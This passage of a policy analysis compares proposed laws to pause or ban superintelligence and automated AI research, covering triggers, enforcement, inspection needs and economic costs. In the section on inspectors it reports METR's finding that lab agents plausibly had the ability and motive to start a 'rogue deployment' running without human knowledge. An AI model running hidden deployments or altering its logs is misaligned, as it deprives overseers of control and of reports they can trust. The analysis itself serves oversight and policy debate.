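Aguirre's limits are far looser. His 2023 paper, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for hard limits on the computing used to train and run neural networks, to prevent superhuman general-purpose AI. His 2025 essay set the limits at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. The training cap is a hundred times the American figure and a thousand times MIRI's. The other texts have no cap on running speed. Aguirre's accounts for the fact that a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it work faster or think for longer.

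By 2025 Aguirre had also changed how he described the systems he wanted to restrict. He reads the "A" in AGI as "autonomous", and worries about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable but narrow, and it isn't autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but has one job. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and fairly intelligent but has little autonomy. Aguirre would leave such tools alone or regulate them lightly, and impose strict liability on developers whose systems combine all three properties.

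This would protect many popular products, including the medical tools that campaigners usually promise to spare, but not general-purpose agents, which companies are making more autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time. Each of these three properties is also a matter of degree, so a regulator would have to choose three cut-offs, while a compute limit needs only one.

### What happens to models already in use?

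The American pause would probably freeze development but leave existing models running. Sanders and Casar wrote of pausing "development", and their summary calls for destroying only superintelligence itself. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call.

But companies usually keep changing a model after releasing it. They correct faults, update its knowledge and train it to refuse new kinds of harmful request. If all of this counts as "development", the pause would block the updates that keep models safe while people continue to use them. If none of it counts, a company could make an old model much stronger through further training. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 operations addresses this problem, but nothing in the published descriptions of the American bill does.

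Existing models might also lose their protection once the pause ended. Any company that builds *or sells* advanced AI would then need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Stan. Today's leading models count as advanced because of how much computing went into them, so their makers would presumably need charters to keep selling them. Developers would also submit plans to the department before starting new systems and need its approval before releasing them to the public.

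The British draft would let companies keep running current models unless a court found one to be superintelligent. The MIRI agreement would also let people keep using current AI, but its training limit is so low that nobody could legally train a replacement for a leading model from scratch. People would be left with the models that existed when the agreement took effect, plus modest improvements.

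### Penalties

The American summary of 3 September lists prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves the company. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Under the British proposal, an individual could go to prison for life for developing superintelligence or automating AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it continued. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined £2 billion at once and then up to about £2.7 million a day. Katalina Hernández warns that companies treat fines as a business expense, and that might still be true of the richest ones. But the court must also confiscate the model, its training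 data, the code and the hardware involved, and normally have them destroyed, which those companies could not absorb as easily as a fine.

The British bill would also bind the Crown, so government departments could not run secret projects that the law bars companies from running. In Britain at least, this would partly address the worry that a ban on companies would leave intelligence agencies free to continue.

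In ControlAI's text, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one about reviewing ministers' explanations to Parliament. Parliament's drafters could easily correct this, but as the text stands, a defence lawyer could use the error to challenge a fine.

Khanna's plan would penalise staff more than companies. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or logging and anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. AI companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the companies.

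### How the restrictions end

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence itself. This is stricter than the FLI statement, whose prohibition ends once its two conditions are met. Congress could repeal the law, but no scientific finding would lift the ban automatically.

The pause on advanced AI would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. When it ended would depend at least as much on politics as on safety. A president could shorten the pause by rushing through weak rules or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty. Developers could not plan for either, because the pause has no final date.

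Scher and colleagues' agreement would postpone superintelligence until people had developed proper ways to deal with the risks, potentially for decades. That is the right kind of condition for a safety treaty, but the restrictions on chips and research would have to last through many changes of government.

| Text | Target | Trigger | What stays legal | How it is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | AI that exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Pause: training with 10^25 operations or more. Ban: meeting the definition; possibly precursor abilities | Smaller systems and probably models already in use | Pause: the new department is staffed and has set rules. Ban: permanent unless Congress repeals it |
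| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (ControlAI) | AI that could overpower or evade the British state | Automated AI research, or work to improve four dangerous skills | Current models; AI research that people approve stage by stage | Parliament changes the law; ministers can revise the precautions |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna's plan) | AI that escapes human control | A model improves itself, or changes its own objectives or controls | Licensed models that people control | Federal safeguards exist and the agency approves the activity |
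| Draft international agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Superintelligence | Training above 10^24 operations, further training above 10^23, or restricted research | Current AI; smaller training runs, with monitoring from 10^22 | Proper safeguards exist, potentially after decades |
| Aguirre's 2025 proposal | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | Training above 10^27 operations, or running above 10^20 a second | Tools that lack at least one of the three properties | Governments agree to raise the caps |

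## Can a line be drawn at AI that improves AI?

Automated AI research drew more attention in 2026 than any other starting point for a ban. Khanna's plan and ControlAI's bill begin there, and Brakel called for limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI) in reply to a joint statement by heads of state about controlling leading models. Such a limit might prevent the one process that could make superintelligence arrive suddenly, without affecting the AI that people use at work. How well this would work depends on whether the law restricts what an AI *can* do or what its developer *lets* it do.

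### How the loop works

AI researchers think of a change to how they train models, write the code, run an experiment and put whatever works into the next model. AI agents can do some of these steps. If the new model is a better researcher than the last, it finds the next improvement sooner, and the cycle shortens again. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre stresses that AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI does more of it.

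Anthropic calls some of these improvements "compute multipliers". In a video for investors, transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company explains that a fourfold multiplier lets it train a model with 25 units of computing instead of 100. Multipliers stack, so a second fourfold multiplier would reduce that to about six units. Anthropic expects Claude to find multipliers entirely by itself one day.

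Whether the loop accelerates depends on two numbers. Let *s* be how much each doubling of efficiency speeds up research, and *d* how much harder the next doubling is to find. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the *n*th takes:

T × (d/s)^(n−1) months

With invented numbers, a first doubling that takes 12 months and AI that makes research 1.5 times faster after each one:

| Each doubling is harder than the last by a factor of | Four doublings with AI researchers | Four doublings with people only (s = 1) |
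|---|---|---|
| 1 (no harder) | 29 months | 48 months |
| 1.5 | 48 months | 98 months |
| 2 | 78 months | 180 months |

In the first row, the first four doublings take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, and the formula allows any number of doublings within 36 months. In reality, the time needed to run experiments and make chips would slow the process down. In the last row, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even with AI's help. Nobody knows *s* and *d* well enough to tell which row is closest to the truth.

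A ban on automated research would move developers from the middle column to the right-hand column. In the first row, this adds 19 months of lead time, more than the 12-month lag of the ordinary regulator in the earlier example, though people would still reach the same point eventually.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a much narrower limit in June 2026, in a thread that Willison reprints. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for advanced AI research, but everyone else could use it that way. Howard thinks the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But the second-best laboratory could use the best model to overtake the first, and a third could then overtake the second. Howard was criticising Anthropic for using its top model in its own research while hindering others who tried to do the same, and he does not want a slowdown.

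### Banning the ability

Training code is software, so an agent that writes good software for an airline can also help to build the next AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) compares how outside customers and OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest among people who were not software developers. Over roughly the same period, the median OpenAI researcher's monthly output from Codex and ChatGPT grew more than 50-fold. Banning the coding ability that OpenAI's researchers use would also take Codex away from its outside customers.

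Developers and evaluators already test commercial agents for the ability to improve AI. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework, and METR examined an earlier version for its potential to automate AI research. If the law banned models at "High", the first version of Codex to reach that level would become illegal for every customer, including those who only wanted to use it to fix a website.

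It is also unclear who should decide whether a model has the ability. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* complains that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement. The paper tentatively proposes a red line at writing a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. Writing one takes a good researcher about two months without AI. This test is more concrete than "High", but reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept, and a model might speed up research a great deal through good engineering without writing a paper NeurIPS would accept.

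Anthropic tried to separate the dangerous use of AI from other uses. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would quietly make the model less effective at requests aimed at developing leading language models, such as requests to design AI chips. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison records that researchers were outraged, partly because users would not know when they were getting worse answers, and that Anthropic backed down.

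Because the percentage is so small, a filter might spare nearly all customers, but only if it is extremely accurate. Of 10,000 requests, about three would be the kind Anthropic wanted to hinder. If the filter also caught 1% of the others by mistake, it would hinder about 100 requests it should have let through. A request to make a data pipeline run faster looks much the same whether the data are for a language model or an insurance company.

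### Banning the activity

The alternative is to let everyone keep the agent but restrict what developers let it do in their laboratories. The law would then have to define the forbidden activity. According to Fortune, some AI companies count any contribution by AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement (RSI), while others count only fully autonomous improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The broad definition would outlaw this mostly mundane practice, while the narrow one might never apply, because a company could always keep one engineer involved.

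The word "self" is also a problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the self in RSI is. Usually a company uses a model, along with engineers and many chips, to make a different model, rather than the model rewriting itself. A law against AI that "modifies itself" could therefore not cover this process at all.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is trying to find a better line. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, IST researcher Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model could do routine work in one setting and something far riskier in another, where it can start training runs without asking. That favours a trigger based on the activity. But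 when IST launched the project, it acknowledged that experts had not agreed on any signals that should prompt closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* lists usable risk thresholds among its goals, so lawmakers do not yet have an accepted standard to adopt.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets two thresholds. The first is when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. At that point, developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, detect agents that misuse computing power, and tell their governments about new catastrophic risks. The second is when AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels of ability. Developers then also need security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing their software.

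The paper proposes these thresholds as triggers for safeguards, not for a ban. Its demand that developers understand the work could still improve a ban by giving meaning to "human approval". An engineer who cannot explain how agents trained a model has not really approved it.

### The same agent in two workplaces

Suppose a bank asks a coding agent to improve its fraud detection, and an AI laboratory asks the same agent to improve its next language model. In both cases, the agent rewrites the software that prepares the data (payment records for the bank, text for the laboratory) and trains several small models. It keeps the best of these models for the bank, and uses them to find the best method for the laboratory's language model.

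| Trigger | Bank | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is able to do AI research | Loses the agent | Loses the agent |
| Anyone uses AI to develop AI | Must stop the fraud project | Must stop the language-model project |
| An agent works on a leading model without human approval | Carries on | Must approve each stage or stop |
| AI doubles the developer's pace of research | Carries on | Carries on until the pace doubles |

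The second rule applies to the bank because a fraud detector is also AI. ControlAI's draft might have the same problem, since a bank that let its agent choose the training methods unsupervised could be guilty of automating AI research. Parliament could solve this by limiting the offence to advanced models.

The third rule fits the purpose best, but the laboratory's test models may be no bigger than the bank's. The laboratory's models matter only because of what it will do with the results. A law that exempted small training runs would miss much of the research it was meant to stop. The law could instead cover all AI research by any company that trains models using more than, say, 10^25 operations. The company might then buy its discoveries from a separate firm that runs only small experiments, so the law would have to cover suppliers too.

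Under this rule, the bank would keep its agent, but it would still have to wait longer for the next version because the laboratory's research would have slowed down.

### What inspectors would have to see

An inspector can test a model's abilities from outside the company, but has to look inside to learn how the company uses it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. To enforce the third rule in the table, inspectors would probably need:

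- the company's strongest internal models, which may be doing research long before customers can use them;
- logs of the training runs that agents start, with the computing power each agent can use without asking;
- a record of who approved the aims and methods of each project, and what they read before approving it;
- the company's own measurements of how fast its models are improving.

Some of this access has a precedent. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its finding that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge. Inspectors would therefore need logs that the agents cannot alter. They would also need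 legal powers, because the companies gave METR this access voluntarily.

Surveying an AI company's staff is a poor way to judge the risk. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on an internal survey about how employees used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions, among other faults. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A regulator who waited for full automation could miss most of the speed-up.

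Human approval gets harder to check as agents do more. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a researcher needed ten minutes to review each hour of agent work, the reviews would take more than seven and a half hours a day. Much of the agents' running time may produce little that needs reviewing, but a company under pressure would be tempted to approve work that nobody had properly read.

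OpenAI wants the law to make AI companies publicly disclose their progress toward recursive self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Disclosure would help regulators notice a change in pace, but they would not be able to tell from company-wide averages whether anyone had approved a particular training run.

### How much of the research AI already does

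OpenAI and Anthropic measure automation in different ways, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Developer | What the figure measures | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents complete unaided | 46% (October 2026) | 23% (March) |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of four to eight human hours | 35% (October) | 13% (March) |
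| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude leads, weighted by human working time | 26% (August) | under 1% (February) |

OpenAI's figures, from its November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the hours are estimates of how long a person would need. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. For example, if a team used agents only for monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code to run finished models (25%), raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 60% would lift the overall success rate from 36% to 57% without any change in the agents.

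Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI notes that the index partly relies on Claude's own ratings. Even if Claude did the 26% of the work it leads in no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models almost twice as fast as before can still be right, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, and METR measured benchmark results instead of hours. But a trigger based on the share of work AI leads could take effect much later than one based on the pace of improvement.

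In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the process, but people remained involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October finding a few weeks later. He called RSI a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes RSI as AI that *helps* scientists build its successors, so he may have meant the broad definition. The situation may also have changed since October. Either way, if a law used the term without defining it, even Google would be unsure whether the law applied.

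### Has AI already crossed the line?

Developers crossed the broadest line, any use of AI to improve AI, years ago. Anthropic may also have crossed its own line, a doubled pace, as Cotra believes it has. AI does not yet do research fully autonomously. In September, Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) reported an OpenAI employee's account that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, but that people still directed the experiments. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that agents did little high-level planning, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

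A rule that requires meaningful human approval falls somewhere between these lines, and the companies may be close to that limit. OpenAI staff told interviewers that the ideas they examined behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Under ControlAI's draft, the work on GPT-6.2 Astra would be legal if a person approved the method beforehand, and possibly a crime if Codex went ahead without that approval.

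A line is much harder to enforce once companies have crossed it, because they would have to give up something they rely on. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. Research managers who feel that way would have a strong reason to look for loopholes.

Lawmakers could draw a line that laboratories have not yet crossed, but laboratories may cross it soon. Median daily use of agents at OpenAI, valued at the prices customers pay, rose from about $600 per researcher in mid-August to $2,400 in October. That is two doublings in roughly two months, in line with Emberson's earlier estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At this rate, use would pass a threshold set ten times above the current level in less than four months. The growth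 cannot continue for long, since five more doublings would bring spending to about $77,000 per researcher per day, and spending is only a rough guide to autonomy. Still, a bill that takes a year to pass would have to set its threshold for laboratories that work quite differently from today's, or give a regulator the power to move it.

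## What would an earlier trigger cost the economy?

The cost of an earlier trigger depends on which AI systems it would block. People and businesses already benefit from the models on sale, and they expect further benefits from better future agents and from AI systems that could speed up science. A freeze would leave existing models available but prevent the better agents. Its effect on science would depend on how much researchers could still do with existing models and small specialised ones.

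| Trigger | Models already in use | Better agents | Faster science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence itself | Kept | Kept until they reach the line | Kept until the systems reach the line |
| Automated AI research without human approval | Kept | Delayed | Kept in fields such as medicine, with models that improve more slowly |
| A strict ban on abilities such as deception | Mostly lost | Lost | Only specialised tools survive |
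| A limit on new training, such as the American pause at 10^25 operations | Kept | Mostly lost | Existing models and smaller specialised ones survive |
| A freeze on anything stronger than today's models | Kept | Lost | Existing models survive; new specialised tools may need an exemption |

Only an outright ban on AI abilities would take away products people use today. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill's sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would ban. This is a serious problem only if the bill bans those traits outright.

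### What existing models earn

Anthropic has published the most detailed recent figures because it sold shares to the public in November. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had slowed and the company was making an operating loss again.

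EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure. Anthropic calculates it by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year.

Much of this comes from agents. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* credits the company's growth in 2026 largely to its coding agent, Claude Code. InterCapital put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year in February, and PitchBook (2026) used the same figure in the second quarter. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since the start of the year, so that figure is a poor guide to the agent's current share of sales.

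AI customers can gain far more than they pay. Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. A team of five costing $200,000 each would have cost $1 million for one year. If engineers' time on the new version cost another $200,000, GitHub would have saved $680,000, more than five times its AI bill.

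Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes an even faster project. One engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. Rewrites suit AI unusually well because the old program defines what the new one has to do. Companies are also less likely to write about rewrites that fail. Still, engineers did both projects with models that a freeze would leave in use.

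National statistics show much smaller gains. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity has been small. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while ordinary labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5%.

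Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is more optimistic. In an interview by Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), he estimated that AI may have raised productivity by about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Half a per cent of American GDP is about $170 billion a year. A freeze would preserve that gain, so most of its cost would be the further gains AI would have brought.

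### What the building boom adds to GDP

Companies are also spending heavily on the data centres that train and run AI. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School projects that this spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year (Brookings, *The $10 trillion question*, 2026). The school quotes him as saying that without data centres "we'd basically be in a recession right now".

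Furman finds a much smaller effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the United States with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and he assumed that 75% of this extra spending went to imports. Imports don't count toward GDP, so that leaves about 0.3% of GDP in American production. The boom's total effect in the model, after allowing for interest rates and other reactions, was also about 0.3% of GDP.

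The rise in share prices that came with the boom has had about as large an effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Together the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both disappeared, growth in Furman's model would be half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower the year after, which is far from a recession. He warns that this is only one model, and he leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

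Imports probably explain most of his disagreement with Van Nieuwerburgh. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) also finds that imports of computers and chips largely cancel the investment when statisticians add up GDP. A freeze wouldn't stop all construction, because companies would still need data centres to run existing models for more customers.

### Losses on models that nobody has built

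A freeze could cause large financial losses even if every existing product stayed on sale, because investors have already paid for products that do not exist yet. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion. A mature company might keep 20% of its revenue as profit and be worth 20 times that profit. On revenue of $81 billion, that comes to $324 billion, which is less than a quarter of Anthropic's valuation. The rest of the valuation depends on expected growth.

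Some of the growth could come from selling today's models more widely, but Anthropic plans on much more than that. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, describes the company's aim of running millions of agents on assignments that last for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, his term for what Anthropic calls "closing the loop", and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, even a trigger aimed only at automated AI research would threaten the plan investors have backed.

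Debts and contracts make the problem worse. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and another $381 billion by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year:

($451.6 billion − $70.7 billion) ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year

If a freeze held revenue at $81 billion, Anthropic could barely pay the first year's bill, before salaries and other costs, and could not pay the later ones. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it. Its customers have made few such commitments, and Franzen reports that 80% of first-half revenue depended on usage. He adds that missing some payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, and its suppliers would then lose money too. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that the industry increasingly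 borrows through structures that hide the real risk.

Households would feel some of this through the stock market. Econbrowser cites an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents a year less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $3 trillion fall would therefore reduce spending by $81 billion, or about 0.24% of GDP. A disorderly fall could do more damage by making everyone cautious. Econbrowser lists a change in expected policy as one possible cause of a fall.

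Adding these losses to the value of the missing agents would count the same profits twice, because share prices already include the profits that investors expect from future products. An earlier trigger also wouldn't be responsible for every fall in share prices. Overpriced AI shares could drop without any ban, and even a ban that started at superintelligence might lower prices the day it passed, if investors had been hoping to own part of a superintelligence.

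### The innovation objection

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the Sanders–Casar announcement the same day. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that a ban would sacrifice these gains because of predictions about what AI might become. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

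Castro contrasts AI's "already tangible" benefits with dire risks that he considers mostly speculative. But those benefits come from existing models, which the American pause would probably leave in use. The pause would take away the benefits of future models, which are also predictions, so a fair comparison would set future benefits against future risks. Castro's argument is still strong for products just beyond the limit, because developers have repeatedly turned better models into more useful agents, while nobody has seen a superintelligence.

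His other objection is that China won't stop just because the United States does, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage and do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic similarly warns investors in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Anthropic has an interest in light regulation, but the risk is real for any company that faces a stricter law than its rivals.

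American companies lead the field, so stopping only them would probably delay the most dangerous work until others caught up. The delay could still have some value if governments used it to negotiate, but the economic cost would start immediately, and Chinese developers could take customers abroad in the meantime. This objection is much weaker against the MIRI draft, because the United States and China would lead it together. The objection also applies to a ban that starts at superintelligence, since China could ignore that too. But an American company that obeyed the later ban would have far fewer products to give up at first.

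### Would narrow tools and wider use be enough?

Supporters of an early trigger reply that society could get much of the benefit from narrow tools and from using existing models better. FLI and Aguirre would both exempt narrow tools. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) also calls for governments to put tools that increase people's autonomy ahead of agents. It argues from post-growth economics, which questions growth as a goal, so its case doesn't depend on narrow tools producing as much growth as agents would.

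The argument for wider use is fairly convincing. Furman told Feng that even if models never improved again, people are using only a small part of what the existing ones can do. He thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI well. Some other firms have become less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with it. If the successful firms made up 10% of the economy and produced 5% more because of AI, total output would be 0.5% higher. If every other firm eventually matched them, it would be 5% higher with no new models.

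However, wider use can't help with tasks that existing models fail at. A business that needs an agent to work for a week can't rely on a model that usually goes wrong on the first day. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. If most of that improvement came from better models, a freeze in March would have prevented much of it.

Medicine provides good evidence that narrow AI tools are useful. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI to read mammograms detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8%, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. An image reader like this has little to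 do with superintelligence, and a sensible ban would still allow it.

Diagnosis is harder to separate from general AI, because a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a system that solved 83% of very difficult simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On its more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A freeze would let hospitals adopt what exists today, but the system draws on general-purpose language models, and a later version might need one that companies could no longer train.

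In science, similarly, a laboratory can train a small model to predict the shapes of proteins, but a system that reads the literature, forms hypotheses and plans experiments needs broad abilities. It is very uncertain how much such systems would add to growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models in which automated research leads to explosive growth and others in which bottlenecks limit growth. In one of these, Davidson's 2026 model, explosive growth requires demanding conditions.

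Narrow tools and wider use of existing models could therefore keep the economic cost of a one- or two-year freeze fairly low. They would reduce the cost of a ten- or twenty-year freeze by less, because firms would eventually run out of new uses for the same models.

### When a pause helps in economic models

Economists have started to model the choice between faster AI and safer AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which AI systems divert some resources away from their owners' purposes, and companies build too much AI because they don't bear the full cost. In its worked example, adding a little AI capacity beyond the level the market chooses is worth about 0.141 per unit to society but costs 0.200. Cutting capacity by 14% maximises human welfare, and cutting further lowers it. In a two-sector version of the model, more AI can be better, so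 the model supports neither a general cut nor a ban. It also treats AI as a quantity, whereas a freeze limits how capable each system is.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses that start at different times. It measures exposure, the danger that accumulates over time, in a scenario where computing power keeps growing during a 12-month pause. A pause at the very start adds only 0.028 of exposure while it lasts, because companies' models are still fairly safe. Afterwards, companies have more computing power and pass through the dangerous stages faster, which lowers exposure by 0.201. Waiting becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, so the two effects cancel out for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and any later pause increases the risk.

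That supports an early trigger, but for a reason many of its supporters would dislike. All the benefit comes from faster progress after the pause, because the paper assumes that nobody learns anything from research during it. If a treaty also stopped the growth in computing power, as the MIRI draft tries to do, the benefit would disappear unless researchers learned something during the pause. And if moving faster makes each stage much more dangerous, catching up could add risk. The AI Futures Project, which publishes the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, fears a very fast takeoff if companies can suddenly use all the computing power that an agreement had kept idle.

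### How much safety would justify the cost?

The US government already puts a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million per statistical life, in 2024 prices. If 13,700 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-13,700 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

American GDP is about $34 trillion, so a freeze that costs 1% of one year's GDP costs $340 billion. Shared among roughly 340 million Americans, that is $1,000 each. The freeze breaks even if it cuts each person's risk of dying in an extinction by:

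$1,000 ÷ $13,700,000 ≈ 0.000073, or about 1 in 13,700

This is 0.0073 percentage points. For someone who, like Scher and colleagues, takes a 10% chance of extinction seriously, it would be enough for the freeze to remove less than a thousandth of that risk.

A long freeze would probably cost more than 1% of one year's GDP. Furman's preferred forecast is that AI helps to raise annual productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5%, while some people in Silicon Valley hope for 10%. Assuming that GDP grows at the same rate as productivity, and ignoring interest, the sum changes like this:

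| What the freeze costs | Cost per American | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP for one year | $1,000 | 0.007 percentage points (1 in 13,700) |
| 1% of today's GDP every year for ten years | $10,000 | 0.07 points (1 in 1,370) |
| Growth of 2% instead of 2.5% for ten years | about $31,000 | 0.23 points (1 in 435) |
| Growth of 1.5% instead of 10% for ten years | about $667,000 | 4.9 points (1 in 21) |

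The third row assumes that wider use of existing models would supply half of the extra growth Furman expects. In the last row, the freeze would have to improve safety a lot to justify its cost. But 10% growth would probably require AI close to superintelligence, so anyone who expects that much growth should also take the danger more seriously. The official value also works less well here, because it is based on what people pay to avoid small risks.

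The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States and everyone who might be born later. Counting them would make preventing extinction worth far more, though a worldwide freeze would also have costs abroad. The calculation also leaves out the damage from a financial crisis, and it holds only if the freeze reduces the risk. If China or a secret project built the same system a year later, an American freeze might only postpone extinction by a year.

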